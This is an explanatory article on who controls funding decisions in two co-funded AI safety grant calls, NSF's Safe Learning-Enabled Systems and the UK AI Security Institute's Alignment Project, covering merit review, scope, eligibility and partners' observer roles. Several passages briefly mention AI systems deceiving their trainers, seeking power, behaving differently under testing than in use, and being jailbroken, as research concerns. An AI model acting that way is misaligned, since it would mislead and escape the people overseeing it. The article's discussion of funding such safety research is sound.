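# Who decides what gets funded in AI safety calls paid for jointly by governments and private funders

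## Co-funded calls, merit review and funder discretion

Public agencies often pay for research through calls, in which an agency publicly invites researchers to submit proposals and funds some of them. A co-funded call is one that a government body and private funders pay for together. Two such calls have supported work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened one in 2023, and the UK's AI Security Institute opened the other in 2025. Agencies and philanthropies ordinarily choose projects by quite different procedures, so a co-funded call raises the question of who picks the projects and by whose rules.

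In February 2023 NSF, the main US federal agency for basic research, invited proposals on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with machine-learning components, from medical tools to autonomous vehicles. In partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, it planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each (NSF, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy advises it on where to give. Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

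The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) put the initial fund at over £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million, plus up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits from Amazon Web Services. The first backers included Canadian and British public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the total had passed £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first 60 projects had received their grants. Applications have since closed,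 and the institute says on the programme's website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

### Other ways of combining money

Private donors can fund research alongside governments without a joint call, for example by giving to an agency's general budget. The agency then chooses both the subjects and the projects, and the donor has no particular call to negotiate over.

In regranting, by contrast, a donor gives to an intermediary, which picks the recipients. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner, who managed Open Philanthropy's grantmaking process, describes a grant to the Future of Life Institute, a private non-profit, that supported the first dedicated round of academic grants in a new field. In 2022 Open Philanthropy did this on a larger scale, awarding $150 million to organisations such as the Gates Foundation to grant onward. Public agencies' rules don't apply to private arrangements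 like these.

Two funders may also back one project separately. Toner writes that Open Philanthropy sometimes paid only part of what a project needed, hoping others would join. Each funder then applies its own procedure without having to adjust to the other.

Funders have to adjust how they make decisions in a co-funded call, because they share one invitation and one set of proposals. The boundary between co-funding and regranting is slightly blurred. Open Philanthropy wrote in its entry for the NSF grant that the programme "will regrant the funds", which is a fair description from the donor's side. But NSF was also spending its own money, and it named its partners on the call and gave them access to the proposals and reviews, none of which an ordinary regrant requires.

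### Merit review

NSF selects proposals through merit review, in which outside experts rate them on published criteria and NSF staff decide after considering the experts' advice. Two criteria apply to every proposal. Intellectual merit is the potential to advance knowledge. Broader impacts is the potential to benefit society, which includes improving the training of the scientific workforce, public understanding of science and national security. NSF requires proposals to do well on both. For each criterion, reviewers consider the potential of the work, its originality, the soundness of the plan, the qualifications of the team and the resources available to it. Individual calls can add criteria, as the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call did.

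An NSF scientist called the programme officer manages each proposal from arrival to recommendation. In the 2023 call, the programme officer read each proposal and usually sent it to three to ten experts outside the agency. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people they wanted to avoid, but the officer was free to ignore them. The reviewers, working individually or as a panel, returned ratings and written comments. The officer then recommended an award or a refusal to the division director, the senior official who gives programme approval. Even after that approval, only a grants and agreements officer could commit money on NSF's behalf. Applicants received the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision.

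The reviewers only advise. NSF tells applicants in its guide to the process that a proposal can win funding without all "excellent" scores and can be turned down with them. One reason high scores don't guarantee funding is that NSF receives far more highly rated proposals than it can fund, so someone has to choose among them. In 2019 it turned down 4,262 proposals that reviewers had rated "Very Good" or higher, worth $2.8 billion, according to NSF's annual digest as reported by FABBS (2021), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations. That figure does not show that staff overruled reviewers, since a shortage of money would produce it even if every officer followed the rankings exactly.

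Staff make that choice using considerations that no single reviewer is in a position to weigh. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists, among others, variety of approaches to an important question, the chance of a transformative result from high-risk work, capacity in a new research area and the special objectives of a programme. Programme officers also look at what NSF already funds. An officer can therefore choose the second-highest-rated proposal, if it addresses a neglected problem, over the highest-rated one on a crowded problem and remain within the rules.

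NSF has recently given its staff a larger role in merit review. *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, an NSF memo of 1 December 2025, cut the normal minimum from three reviews to two and let an internal review replace one of them when NSF cannot get enough outside reviews. It also announced that programme officers would be able to recommend an award without a panel discussion. Management gave a smaller workforce and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown as reasons. The deadlines for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems fell in May 2023 and January 2024, before these changes, so its proposals came under the older, more demanding rules.

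### Funder discretion

Funder discretion means that a funder's own staff or leaders select grants on their own judgement, with no duty to follow outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy described its version in an account that gives payment times for 2023, the year of the NSF call. It had no standard application process and rarely asked for formal proposals. A staff member, the grant investigator, usually began with a one-hour conversation with the possible recipient. Over the next one to three months, the investigator worked out the case for the grant, which took perhaps two to ten hours of the recipient's time. The investigator then wrote up the case and decided together with senior leadership whether to go ahead.

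In practice, Open Philanthropy's staff and leaders made the choice, though formally it was not yet final. Open Philanthropy generally recommended grants and left payment to a partner such as Good Ventures, which ran legal checks and its own approval process. Of more than 3,500 formal recommendations, over 99.5% led to a grant, and most of the others did not because the recipient cancelled.

The process is largely the same under the new name. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes an added early stage, which some of its funds skip, where senior staff agree that an idea deserves investigation. The organisation occasionally runs open calls, but its staff find most recipients themselves. Researchers they don't notice may never be considered, whereas anyone eligible can submit a proposal to NSF.

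Toner argues that a small number of decision-makers can act on detailed knowledge that a larger group would struggle to absorb, and can back long-term or risky work without easily verifiable evidence. Open Philanthropy turned this idea into a rule of thumb it called 50/40/10. Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of a specialist's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% could go ahead on the specialist's judgement with only basic checks. Open Philanthropy thus deliberately allowed up to half of a portfolio to consist of grants that had not persuaded the specialist's superiors. The argument depends heavily on the quality of the specialist, and Toner acknowledges this when she describes how carefully the organisation chose the people it trusted.

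### Two ends of a range

Few funders rely entirely on merit review or entirely on their own discretion. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, distinguishes ways of delegating based on the project, the person and the process. He observes that most organisations he has seen combine several. NSF staff assess proposals for urgent research (the RAPID scheme) and early exploratory work (EAGER) without outside review, which looks much like funder discretion inside a public agency.

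Philanthropies can ask outsiders for advice. Before it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, Open Philanthropy (2017) talked to several other organisations and to its own technical advisers. It was free to weigh their views as it liked. Two of the technical advisers were OpenAI researchers, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. NSF takes care to choose reviewers with no conflict of interest with the proposal.

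Strictly speaking, an NSF programme officer has no duty to follow the reviewers either. But in an ordinary competition NSF staff must obtain outside reviews based on published criteria, then give the applicant those reviews and a reason for the decision, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff owed an explanation mainly to their own leadership. A funder's review norms are its rules and habits about who assesses proposals, what criteria they use, who decides and what applicants are told. Partners in a co-funded call may have very different norms.

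### Five control points

A control point is a stage at which someone can change which projects get money. A call has five:

1. Scope, which is what the call will and will not fund, fixed before any proposal arrives.
2. Eligibility, or who may apply.
3. Assessment, where someone chooses the readers and the criteria and the readers rate the proposals.
4. The final decision on which proposals receive an award.
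5. The terms of the money, including what a recipient must agree to and whether a funder's contribution is pooled for all projects or earmarked, so that it may go only to certain projects or applicants.

To see why it helps to distinguish them, suppose a national science agency and a foundation plan a joint call on AI safety. A university team wants $600,000 to build a monitor that detects when a language model behaves differently during testing than in ordinary use.

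The agency's first draft of the call covers only robots and vehicles. Months before the deadline, the foundation's staff ask to include language models as well, and the agency agrees. Otherwise the team could not have applied, and the reviewers would not have known that its proposal had been ruled out. The agency prevails on eligibility. Its standing rules limit grants to domestic universities and non-profits, so the team drops a member who works at a start-up abroad, although the foundation would have been glad to pay her.

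The agency also assesses proposals in its usual way. Its programme officer picks four reviewers, most of them specialists in software verification, and one reviewer finds the team's mathematics thin. The proposal ranks twelfth. A foundation specialist who knew the team's earlier work might have ranked it first. The pooled money covers ten awards, so the funding line, the point in the ranking where the money runs out, falls after tenth place. The programme officer passes over a higher-ranked project because it repeats work that the agency already supports, which moves the team up to eleventh, still one place short. However, the foundation has earmarked part of its contribution for work on language models, and enough of that money remains for the agency to fund the team. The agency had the legal authority to decide, but the team would have received nothing without the earmark.

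The foundation requires the team to release its code within six months as a condition of funding. The university's lawyers object, then accept. If they had refused, the money would have gone to the next language-model proposal on the list. The terms therefore belong among the control points, even though they seem to take effect after the proposals have been chosen.

No single party decided what got funded in this story. The foundation got its way on scope and terms, the agency got its way on eligibility and assessment, and the final decision required both. A real call can divide control in the same way. NSF wrote in its 2023 call that its partners would "only observe" the review and that NSF would make the awards. This establishes who controlled assessment and the final decision, but not who shaped the scope. Merit review and funder discretion can also apply at the same control point. Under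 the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, a panel assesses full applications to the Alignment Project, and each funder in the coalition may also score them by its own criteria.

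## Choosing the scope and who may apply

A call's scope and eligibility rules exclude some projects before any reviewer reads a proposal. Some researchers see that their idea does not fit and don't apply. Others apply anyway, and the agency's staff reject their proposals without sending them to reviewers.

A private partner with no vote on proposals can still influence these rules while the agency is drafting the call. The agency needs the partner to agree to pay, so the partner can ask for different wording or withdraw. It loses most of that leverage once the call opens. For both programmes, there is little evidence from the drafting stage to show whether a partner used this leverage.

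### What NSF would fund

NSF wanted general methods for building learning-enabled systems that are safe "with high levels of confidence". Developers usually test machine-learning systems on a fixed set of examples, but NSF argued that good results on such a test give only limited assurance about unfamiliar conditions. It conceded that verifying safety for every possible input may be impossible. Researchers would often have to test systems on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic environments instead, and monitor them for anomalies after deployment. Safety claims had to cover the behaviour of the complete system as well as its learned parts, and rest on rigorous evidence from either mathematical proof or analysis supported by experiments.

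Applicants had up to 15 pages to describe a project, and the description had to include four sections under fixed headings:

- Components: the parts of the system, and why they are appropriate for it.
- Rationale: what safety means for this system, in plain language but with a precise mathematical or empirical basis, and why it is critical.
- Safety Plan: the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and the techniques for establishing how far the safety properties hold.
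- Validation: how the team will test those techniques through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual systems.

NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections. It did the same with proposals for grants above $800,000 if the validation plan included no experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. The four headings also served as extra review criteria.

Some kinds of research fit these headings much more easily than others. Suppose a team wants to show that a warehouse robot will not hit people. The components are a camera, a vision network and a controller. Safety means keeping a stated distance from anyone nearby, with a stated probability of error. The team assumes a certain range of lighting and a maximum walking speed, and it can validate its plan on a real robot. A team that wants to find out how a language model stores facts would find the headings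 harder to fill in, because its model has no obvious environment and the project may be years away from an end-to-end claim. The second team could still apply, because NSF allowed an empirical definition of safety, but researchers in formal verification and control engineering already wrote in roughly the form that NSF asked for.

NSF defined the systems broadly. Besides medical tools and vehicles, it mentioned criminal justice, finance and "foundational" systems that others might later apply in many domains. That last category came closest to naming large language models. When NSF later announced $10.9 million in funding, it said the programme included "generative AI technologies", which was clearer than the wording applicants had worked from.

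The call also listed work it would not fund. Some exclusions only kept the call on topic, such as the one on applying existing machine-learning methods without attention to robustness, rare events or other aspects of safety. Two others could rule out work that many AI safety researchers consider part of their field.

NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. A project could study how a car's vision handles freak weather but not how it handles an attacker trying to fool it, even if the mathematics was nearly the same. The exclusion would also have ruled out many projects on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety training. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, which announced a roughly $40 million call in 2025, listed adversarial machine learning, including jailbreaks, as one of five broad categories that Open Philanthropy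 wanted to fund. The exclusion was therefore probably NSF's choice, although Open Philanthropy's priorities may have changed in the two years between the calls.

NSF also ruled out proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. AI safety researchers worry that some work presented as safety research mostly makes AI systems more capable. The forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, which announced the call to them, said that research with the side effect of making AI much more capable was explicitly out of scope. A commenter objected that the exclusion was narrower than that, which seems right. For example, a tool that revealed how models work could speed up the development of more powerful models without being designed to raise accuracy, and the exclusion would not have stopped NSF from funding it.

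### Traces of the partner in NSF's text

NSF listed four of its programme officers as contacts for the call and named no author. One way to look for Open Philanthropy's influence is to compare the call with its 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, and parts of the two are strikingly similar in wording. Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), wrote a topic prompt for the 2021 request.

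| NSF, 2023 | Open Philanthropy's request, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Silent failures such as "competently achieving unintended objectives" | "Competent misgeneralization", in which a system keeps its capabilities in a new setting but pursues an undesirable objective |
| "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" | Research towards the ability to "reverse engineer" trained networks into algorithms that people can understand (Olah) |
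| Finding unexpected behaviour that black-box testing alone would miss | Catching "the things we didn't think to test for" (Olah) |

The first row shows most clearly that someone familiar with the concerns of alignment research contributed to NSF's call. Engineers ordinarily worry that a system will fail at its task, for instance that a delivery robot will crash. Alignment researchers also worry that a system will skilfully pursue the wrong goal. For example, a robot that learned to drive to the loading bay because its parcels were always there might still drive there after someone has moved the parcels.

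That person need not have worked for Open Philanthropy. The 2021 request was public, and Open Philanthropy had asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, to comment on its plans beforehand (*Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP*). An NSF programme officer could have read it, or learned the same ideas from academics who were already using them. Open Philanthropy might also have joined because NSF's draft already contained ideas it liked, in which case the similarity led to the partnership rather than resulting from it.

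We also can't use vocabulary to tell who wrote which parts of the text, because either NSF or Open Philanthropy could have written both the passages on verification and those on unintended goals. Olah himself compared reverse-engineering a network to the way software engineers read and verify code. Open Philanthropy recommended a separate grant of $309,441 to the US National Academies for work on machine learning in safety-critical environments, which is close to the language of NSF's call. In the entry for its grant to NSF, Open Philanthropy described the aim as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems.

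In 2021 Open Philanthropy said it feared that AI systems more capable than humans might acquire undesirable objectives, deceive the people who train them and take power. It required applicants to say how their projects would help prevent such failures. NSF did not mention deception or power-seeking, and its applicants could win a grant without having a view on either. If Open Philanthropy negotiated over the scope, it did not get, or perhaps did not want, a call based on its own concerns.

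There is some evidence of negotiations. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* says the call came after "a year of negotiation", and its author thanked Open Philanthropy for support that was "essential to creating this opportunity". Counting back a year from February 2023 puts the start of the talks in early 2022, around the time Open Philanthropy's own request closed. The author picked out NSF's passages on reverse-engineering, monitoring and the accuracy exclusion as the ones that mattered to safety researchers. However, the post does not specify who negotiated or over what, so the talks could have been largely about the size of the contribution, the legal agreement or access to the reviews.

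NSF wrote that the programme "builds on the joint goals" of the three organisations. This and the post make it likely that Open Philanthropy had some say over the scope. If its money really was essential, it was in a strong position to ask for changes, but which sentences it changed, if any, remains unknown.

### The Alignment Project's research agenda

It is clearer who wrote the scope for the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a research agenda in its own name that sets out two challenges. The first, which AISI calls control, is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them. The second, which it calls alignment, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

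AISI then divided these challenges into questions for particular academic disciplines, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) names information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic and game theory, cognitive science, and benchmark design among the priorities. The division was meant to let specialists go straight to the questions in their own field without first learning the whole subject.

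Many of the questions concern scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems on work too difficult for them to check directly. In one approach, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Complexity theorists and cognitive scientists can both contribute without building a new AI system. Complexity theorists have long studied what a weak checker can learn from a powerful but untrustworthy source, so they can try to prove when an honest debater would win. Cognitive scientists can study the mistakes a human judge would make.

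The Alignment Project said on the Alignment Forum that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". AISI's staff used their discretion as funders before the competition began, by judging what the field was neglecting and writing it into the scope, much as an Open Philanthropy specialist might pursue a neglected topic. If they had left the scope open and let reviewers from the same community rank everything, the neglected areas might well have ended up near the bottom. But the staff may be wrong about what is underrated, and the introduction to the agenda offers no evidence that they are right.

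But AISI did not limit applicants to its listed priorities. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI invited projects on the two challenges even if they addressed none of the listed problems, and referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control. Its answers to applicants' questions widened the scope further (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025)). Research on software and hardware security was acceptable if the applicant linked it to AI safety and security risks, and so were data privacy, vision models and non-technical work such as policy studies. AISI advised researchers to apply if they were in doubt, and said it would decide.

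The two scopes sort projects differently. A mathematician with a theorem about debate and no plan to test it on a real system would have had nothing to put under NSF's Validation heading, but would have clearly fit AISI's agenda. A team defending language models against jailbreaks would have fallen under NSF's exclusion of adversaries, whereas AISI could have accepted its work as either security or control. The warehouse robot team, which fit NSF's headings easily, would have had to persuade AISI that its work was relevant to misaligned AI.

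NSF's rules were stricter, and applicants could largely predict how the rules would apply to them. AISI was more flexible, so its staff had to judge whether an unusual idea was relevant once it had been submitted. AISI therefore made part of the decision about scope during the first round of assessment.

### Advisers and backers

AISI does not say that any of its backers helped to write the agenda. It says that much of the difference in detail between topics reflects what its own alignment and control teams, "or our collaborators", have worked on so far. It does not name the collaborators. They may be academics who write papers with AISI's researchers, and the phrase is too vague to count as evidence that funders took part.

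Anthropic has the most visible connection to the research agenda of any backer, because it was in the coalition at the launch and UK AISI recommends its list of research ideas. This is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the agenda, since AISI recommends lists from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research alongside it, and neither was a backer. The backers that joined after the launch came too late to shape the first round as funders. AISI announced them with the first grants, months after applicants had written their proposals to the published agenda. They could still influence a later version, and AISI says it intends to fill in the less developed areas.

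The programme also has a board of expert advisers, who "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to UK AISI. It lists seven:

- Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute.
- Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who also directs research at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing.
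- Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.
- Sydney Levine, a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, whose place AISI marks as "TBC" (to be confirmed).
- Andrea Lincoln, an assistant professor of computer science at Boston University.
- Marcelo Mattar, an assistant professor of psychology and neural science at New York University.
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive and founder of Redwood Research.

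The advisers' backgrounds match the agenda fairly well. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praise the project for seeking provable guarantees of alignment, which is the aim of its more theoretical questions. Mattar makes the case for cognitive science, and Shlegeris's organisation specialises in control. The advisers may have influenced the agenda, or AISI may have recruited people who already agreed with it. AISI does not say whether the advisers saw the text before publication or can insist on changes. The word "guide" suggests that they advise on subjects rather than vote on projects.

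### Who may apply

The programmes differ even more on eligibility than on scope. The NSF's eligibility rules are in its 2023 call, and the Alignment Project's are in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and the institute's answers to applicants.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Accredited institutions with a US campus | Any institution that its own country's research funding agency can fund |
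| Non-profits | US organisations with direct ties to research or education | Relevant organisations registered in their own country |
| Companies | Not eligible | Eligible, on additional terms |
| Researchers without an institution | Not eligible | Welcome, usually through a host organisation |
| Funders' own employees | Barred from any role in a proposal | No specific bar in the eligibility statement |
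| Several proposals from one person | One per deadline, and at most two awards in all | Allowed if each is distinct |

NSF's rules excluded universities without a US campus, so Bengio's university in Montreal could not have applied, though Goldwasser's in Berkeley could. Companies, including those that build the most capable AI systems, could not lead a project or receive a grant directly. Their staff could still take part in a university's proposal, and NSF's sample list of project personnel includes an unpaid collaborator from a corporation.

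One reader of the forum post asked why applicants had to be in the US, and NSF gave no reason in its call. The restriction almost certainly came from NSF. Open Philanthropy had opened its own 2021 request to anyone, including people in industry and people working independently, but it accepted a narrower set of applicants when it paid into NSF's programme.

The ban on the philanthropies' employees was unusually thorough. Staff of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, or write a letter of support. The most obvious purpose was to prevent a conflict of interest, since the partners would see their competitors' proposals and reviews. By banning letters, NSF also prevented a partner without a vote from using one to tell reviewers which team it preferred. NSF did not bar researchers who already had grants from Open Philanthropy, so the people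 whose work the philanthropy knew best could still apply.

The coalition's money directly affected who could apply to the Alignment Project. UK AISI told companies that "certain funders" would accept them, and that they might receive venture capital, in which the investor takes a share of the company, instead of the grant a university would receive. A start-up's chances therefore depended on whether at least one partner was willing to back businesses. The partners could also set additional terms for companies. In the NSF programme, private money did not add a category of applicant.

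British subsidy law could also exclude companies. An organisation that sold goods or services might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in a certain class of UK subsidy over the previous three financial years. The limit was most likely to affect British start-ups that had already relied on public grants, and it generally did not apply to universities or charities.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invited independent teams from anywhere in the world, but its application form required a legal organisation. It therefore paired independent researchers, case by case, with a host that would receive and manage the money. The lead applicant also needed an employment contract with the host for the length of the grant. This ruled out most PhD students as leaders, since universities typically do not employ them, though they could join a project led by someone else. Career changers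 could apply, but AISI warned that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered relevant work. All applicants had to pass checks on their legal status and finances.

The length of the grants probably discouraged some eligible people from applying. NSF offered up to three years for its smaller projects and four for its larger ones, long enough to support a doctoral student for much of a thesis. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. It would pay a PhD student to work on a project but did not intend to fund a full four-year doctorate. A professor who had to recruit a student before starting would have found NSF's grants easier to use, while a team already in place could begin work for AISI within weeks of signing.

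## NSF's programme: peer review with the philanthropy as observer

Proposals that met NSF's scope and eligibility rules went through its ordinary merit review. The co-funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, took part as observers who could watch the review and see its documents but could not vote.

### From submission to award

Suppose the warehouse robot team applies for $1.2 million at the second deadline, in January 2024. It would be competing for one of at most four awards that NSF planned per deadline for "Synergy" projects, those with budgets over $800,000. NSF planned at most five per deadline for smaller "Foundation" projects.

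A programme officer first checks that the proposal meets the requirements. NSF listed four officers for the programme, from three divisions of its computing directorate. The officer then picks the outside reviewers, usually three to ten. The team must submit a list of everyone involved in the project, including unpaid collaborators and advisory committee members. NSF staff use this list when they choose reviewers, presumably to avoid people with a stake in the result.

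The choice of reviewers could easily decide the outcome in a field as unsettled as AI safety. A control engineer might admire the robot team's error bounds, while someone who studies how AI systems acquire unintended goals might think the team had bounded the wrong risk. NSF removes the names from the reviews it shares, so outsiders can't tell how many of the reviewers came from AI safety research.

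Some reviewers work alone, which NSF calls ad hoc review, while others sit on a panel that discusses a group of proposals and writes a summary of its view of each. In both cases, a single summary rating has to cover the two general criteria, the four headings specific to the call, and the team's plans for managing data and mentoring postdoctoral researchers. NSF gave no weights for these in the call, so a reviewer who cared mostly about mathematical novelty and one who cared mostly about the safety plan could both follow the instructions and reach different ratings.

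NSF's staff do not weigh the two general criteria equally either. The National Science Board (2025), NSF's governing body, reported a staff survey in which 61% of respondents said they put more weight on intellectual merit than on broader impacts. Nearly all (96%) found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but little more than half said the same of broader impacts. The survey covered NSF as a whole, so the four officers here may have differed. Still, an argument that a project would prevent serious harm from AI fits most naturally under broader impacts, which staff tend to weight less and find harder to judge. The call-specific criteria partly made up for this, because every team had to argue under "Rationale" that its safety properties were critical.

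The officer then sends a recommendation to the division director. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the director generally made the final decision under this system, and both officials were career civil servants. NSF aimed to decide within six months of the deadline, so the robot team could expect an answer by about mid-July 2024.

If a proposal is recommended for funding, NSF's grants staff check its business, financial and policy aspects, and a grants and agreements officer issues the award. NSF warned applicants not to treat a budget discussion with a programme officer as a promise. A team that hired an engineer because of such a discussion would do so at its own risk.

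### What the partners could see

Under the call, NSF would "manage and conduct the peer review process" and "make award decisions", while its two partners would "only observe the review process". The partners would also be able to see the proposals and material from the review, "such as unattributed reviews and panel summaries".

The partners therefore did not choose reviewers, rate proposals or approve awards. But NSF left open whether observing the process meant sitting in on panel meetings or only reading the papers afterwards. The words "such as" also allow for other documents, perhaps including the programme officers' reasons for their recommendations.

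Timing matters more, but NSF did not specify when its philanthropic partner saw the reviews. If the partner saw them only after NSF had announced the awards, it could learn from them but could not affect that round. If it saw them while the programme officer was still choosing, it could at least have commented, though NSF did not have to act on its comments.

The partners' access continued after the awards. Grant holders had to report to NSF on their results, participants and publications every year and at the end of the grant, and NSF promised to share information from these reports with both partners. Grant holders also had to acknowledge the partners' support in their reports and publications. NSF suggested saying that the work was partly paid for "by funds provided to the National Science Foundation" by the two partners.

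This information was probably valuable to Open Philanthropy, which finds most of its grant recipients through its own staff. Its $5 million gave it no vote, but it could read proposals from academics it had never met, along with several experts' opinions of each, and then follow the winners for up to four years. If the confidentiality rules allowed, it could also use what it learned to choose whom to approach about its own grants.

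### The $20 million

NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years. The limits on awards add up to that annual figure: five Foundation projects at a maximum of $800,000 each ($4 million) and four Synergy projects at a maximum of $1.5 million each ($6 million). The first round totalled $10.9 million, by NSF's account.

Open Philanthropy's $5 million is a quarter of the planned $20 million only if NSF counted it within that total, as the wording of the acknowledgement suggests. The grant is probably the two private partners' combined contribution, since Good Ventures usually paid for the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy mentions no further payments in its entry for the grant.

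A quarter is not an unusually large private share of an NSF call. UIDP's *Industry Government Joint Solicitations* (2022), a guide from an association of universities and companies, lists an NSF education programme in which private funders provided $11 million of the $21 million.

NSF required the acknowledgement from every grant holder, without distinguishing projects that the partners had paid for from those they had not. This fits pooled contributions much better than earmarked ones. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy reserved part of its money for a favoured subject, as the imaginary foundation in the earlier example did.

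### Whether the partners could hold money back

A co-funder without a vote could still have a veto in practice if it could refuse to pay for projects it disliked. NSF did not address this in the call. The best evidence is the section of the U.S. Code headed *General authority of Foundation*, which allows NSF to accept donated funds only if the donor gives them "without restriction" other than that they serve one or more of NSF's general purposes. The only exception is for prize competitions in basic research.

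Read strictly, that would rule out even a gift for AI safety, but NSF evidently reads it more loosely. UIDP records that for NSF's 2022 call for AI research institutes, companies promised "unrestricted donations" to fund institutes on selected themes. NSF apparently considers a donation unrestricted if the donor chooses the theme and NSF chooses the recipients. The $5 million seems likely to have come in on the same basis, since Open Philanthropy described it as a grant to NSF. If so, the partners could choose the programme but could not make their money conditional on particular awards.

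It is harder to say whether the partners could have pulled out between the two rounds, because their signed agreement with NSF does not appear to be public. NSF's published template for new partnerships, *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), lets either side leave with 90 days' written notice. The memorandum is not legally enforceable and commits neither side to spend anything. However, written commitments that a partner has already made survive its departure, so its remaining obligations depend largely on what else it has signed.

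The deadlines for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were almost eight months apart. On terms like those in the template, Open Philanthropy could have seen the first awards, disliked them and given notice before the second round. If half of its grant was meant for each year, NSF would have lost $2.5 million, enough for about three Foundation projects. The threat of withdrawal would be real but blunt, because Open Philanthropy would take money from the whole programme over the projects it disliked and lose its access to the next set of proposals. If it had paid the full $5 million at the start, it could not have made this threat.

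NSF says that there is no single model for partnerships, and its general policy suggests that partners negotiate their role case by case. As NSF now describes the process, the two sides first agree on a topic and sign a memorandum, usually in less than a month. They then jointly develop the programme's focus and write a partnership management plan, which covers money, timelines and the partner's "desired level of involvement" with proposals and grant holders. The philanthropy therefore probably negotiated its observer status and could have had a different role, although the process may have been different in 2022 and 2023.

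Philanthropies seem unsure where NSF's limits are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report* recommends clear guidance on "partnership mechanisms, processes, and boundaries".

### Influence without a vote

A partner may be able to influence funding decisions without a vote or a veto if NSF's staff want it to give again. Suppose eight Synergy proposals are rated "Very Good" or better, but there is only money for four. The programme officer may properly choose any four of them. Two are about language models, and the officer knows that Open Philanthropy cares about language models, will read the reviews and might pay for a third year. Without any request from Open Philanthropy, the officer funds both and records, truthfully, that they open up a new research area. Someone who later read the file could not tell whether the officer would have made the same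 decision anyway.

NSF staff have some reason to please partners. The agency calls partnerships a strategic priority and sets performance goals for them in its annual plan. It also advertises its merit review to potential partners as a benefit of working with NSF.

That last point cuts both ways, since a partner that wanted NSF's review for its rigour would have less reason to return if it saw staff bending the results. There are other reasons to doubt that the effect was large:

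- Any later gift would go to the agency, and a programme officer with a career post would gain little from it personally.
- Three quarters of the planned money was NSF's own.
- The division director had to agree with each recommendation.
- The partners did not learn who wrote which review, so they could not easily reward or lobby reviewers.
- Their employees could not join proposals or write letters for them.

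NSF's ban on voluntary cost sharing, where applicants offer to cover part of a project's costs from other sources, may also have helped. Granted AI, a vendor that writes about grants, discusses the same ban in a later NSF call with a private co-funder. Without the ban, an applicant with ties to a philanthropy could make a proposal more attractive by offering extra money. In the 2023 call, the ban stopped teams from using existing Open Philanthropy grants in this way. NSF restricts cost sharing generally, so it probably did not include the ban because of Open Philanthropy.

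Under NSF's 2026 template, partner staff who see non-public information must meet the same conflict-of-interest standards as NSF staff and reviewers, and are expected to sign the same form. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's staff signed such a form in 2023, but NSF would probably not have given them confidential proposals without a similar undertaking.

Most of these safeguards are meant to stop the partner from actively interfering. They do much less to stop an officer from favouring proposals that the officer guesses the partner would like. The outside reviews limit this influence, because an officer would find it hard to justify funding a proposal that the reviewers had rated poorly. The partner's presumed preferences could plausibly decide between strong proposals, but probably could not get a weak one funded. With about nine awards a year, even one or two such decisions would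 affect a noticeable share of the programme.

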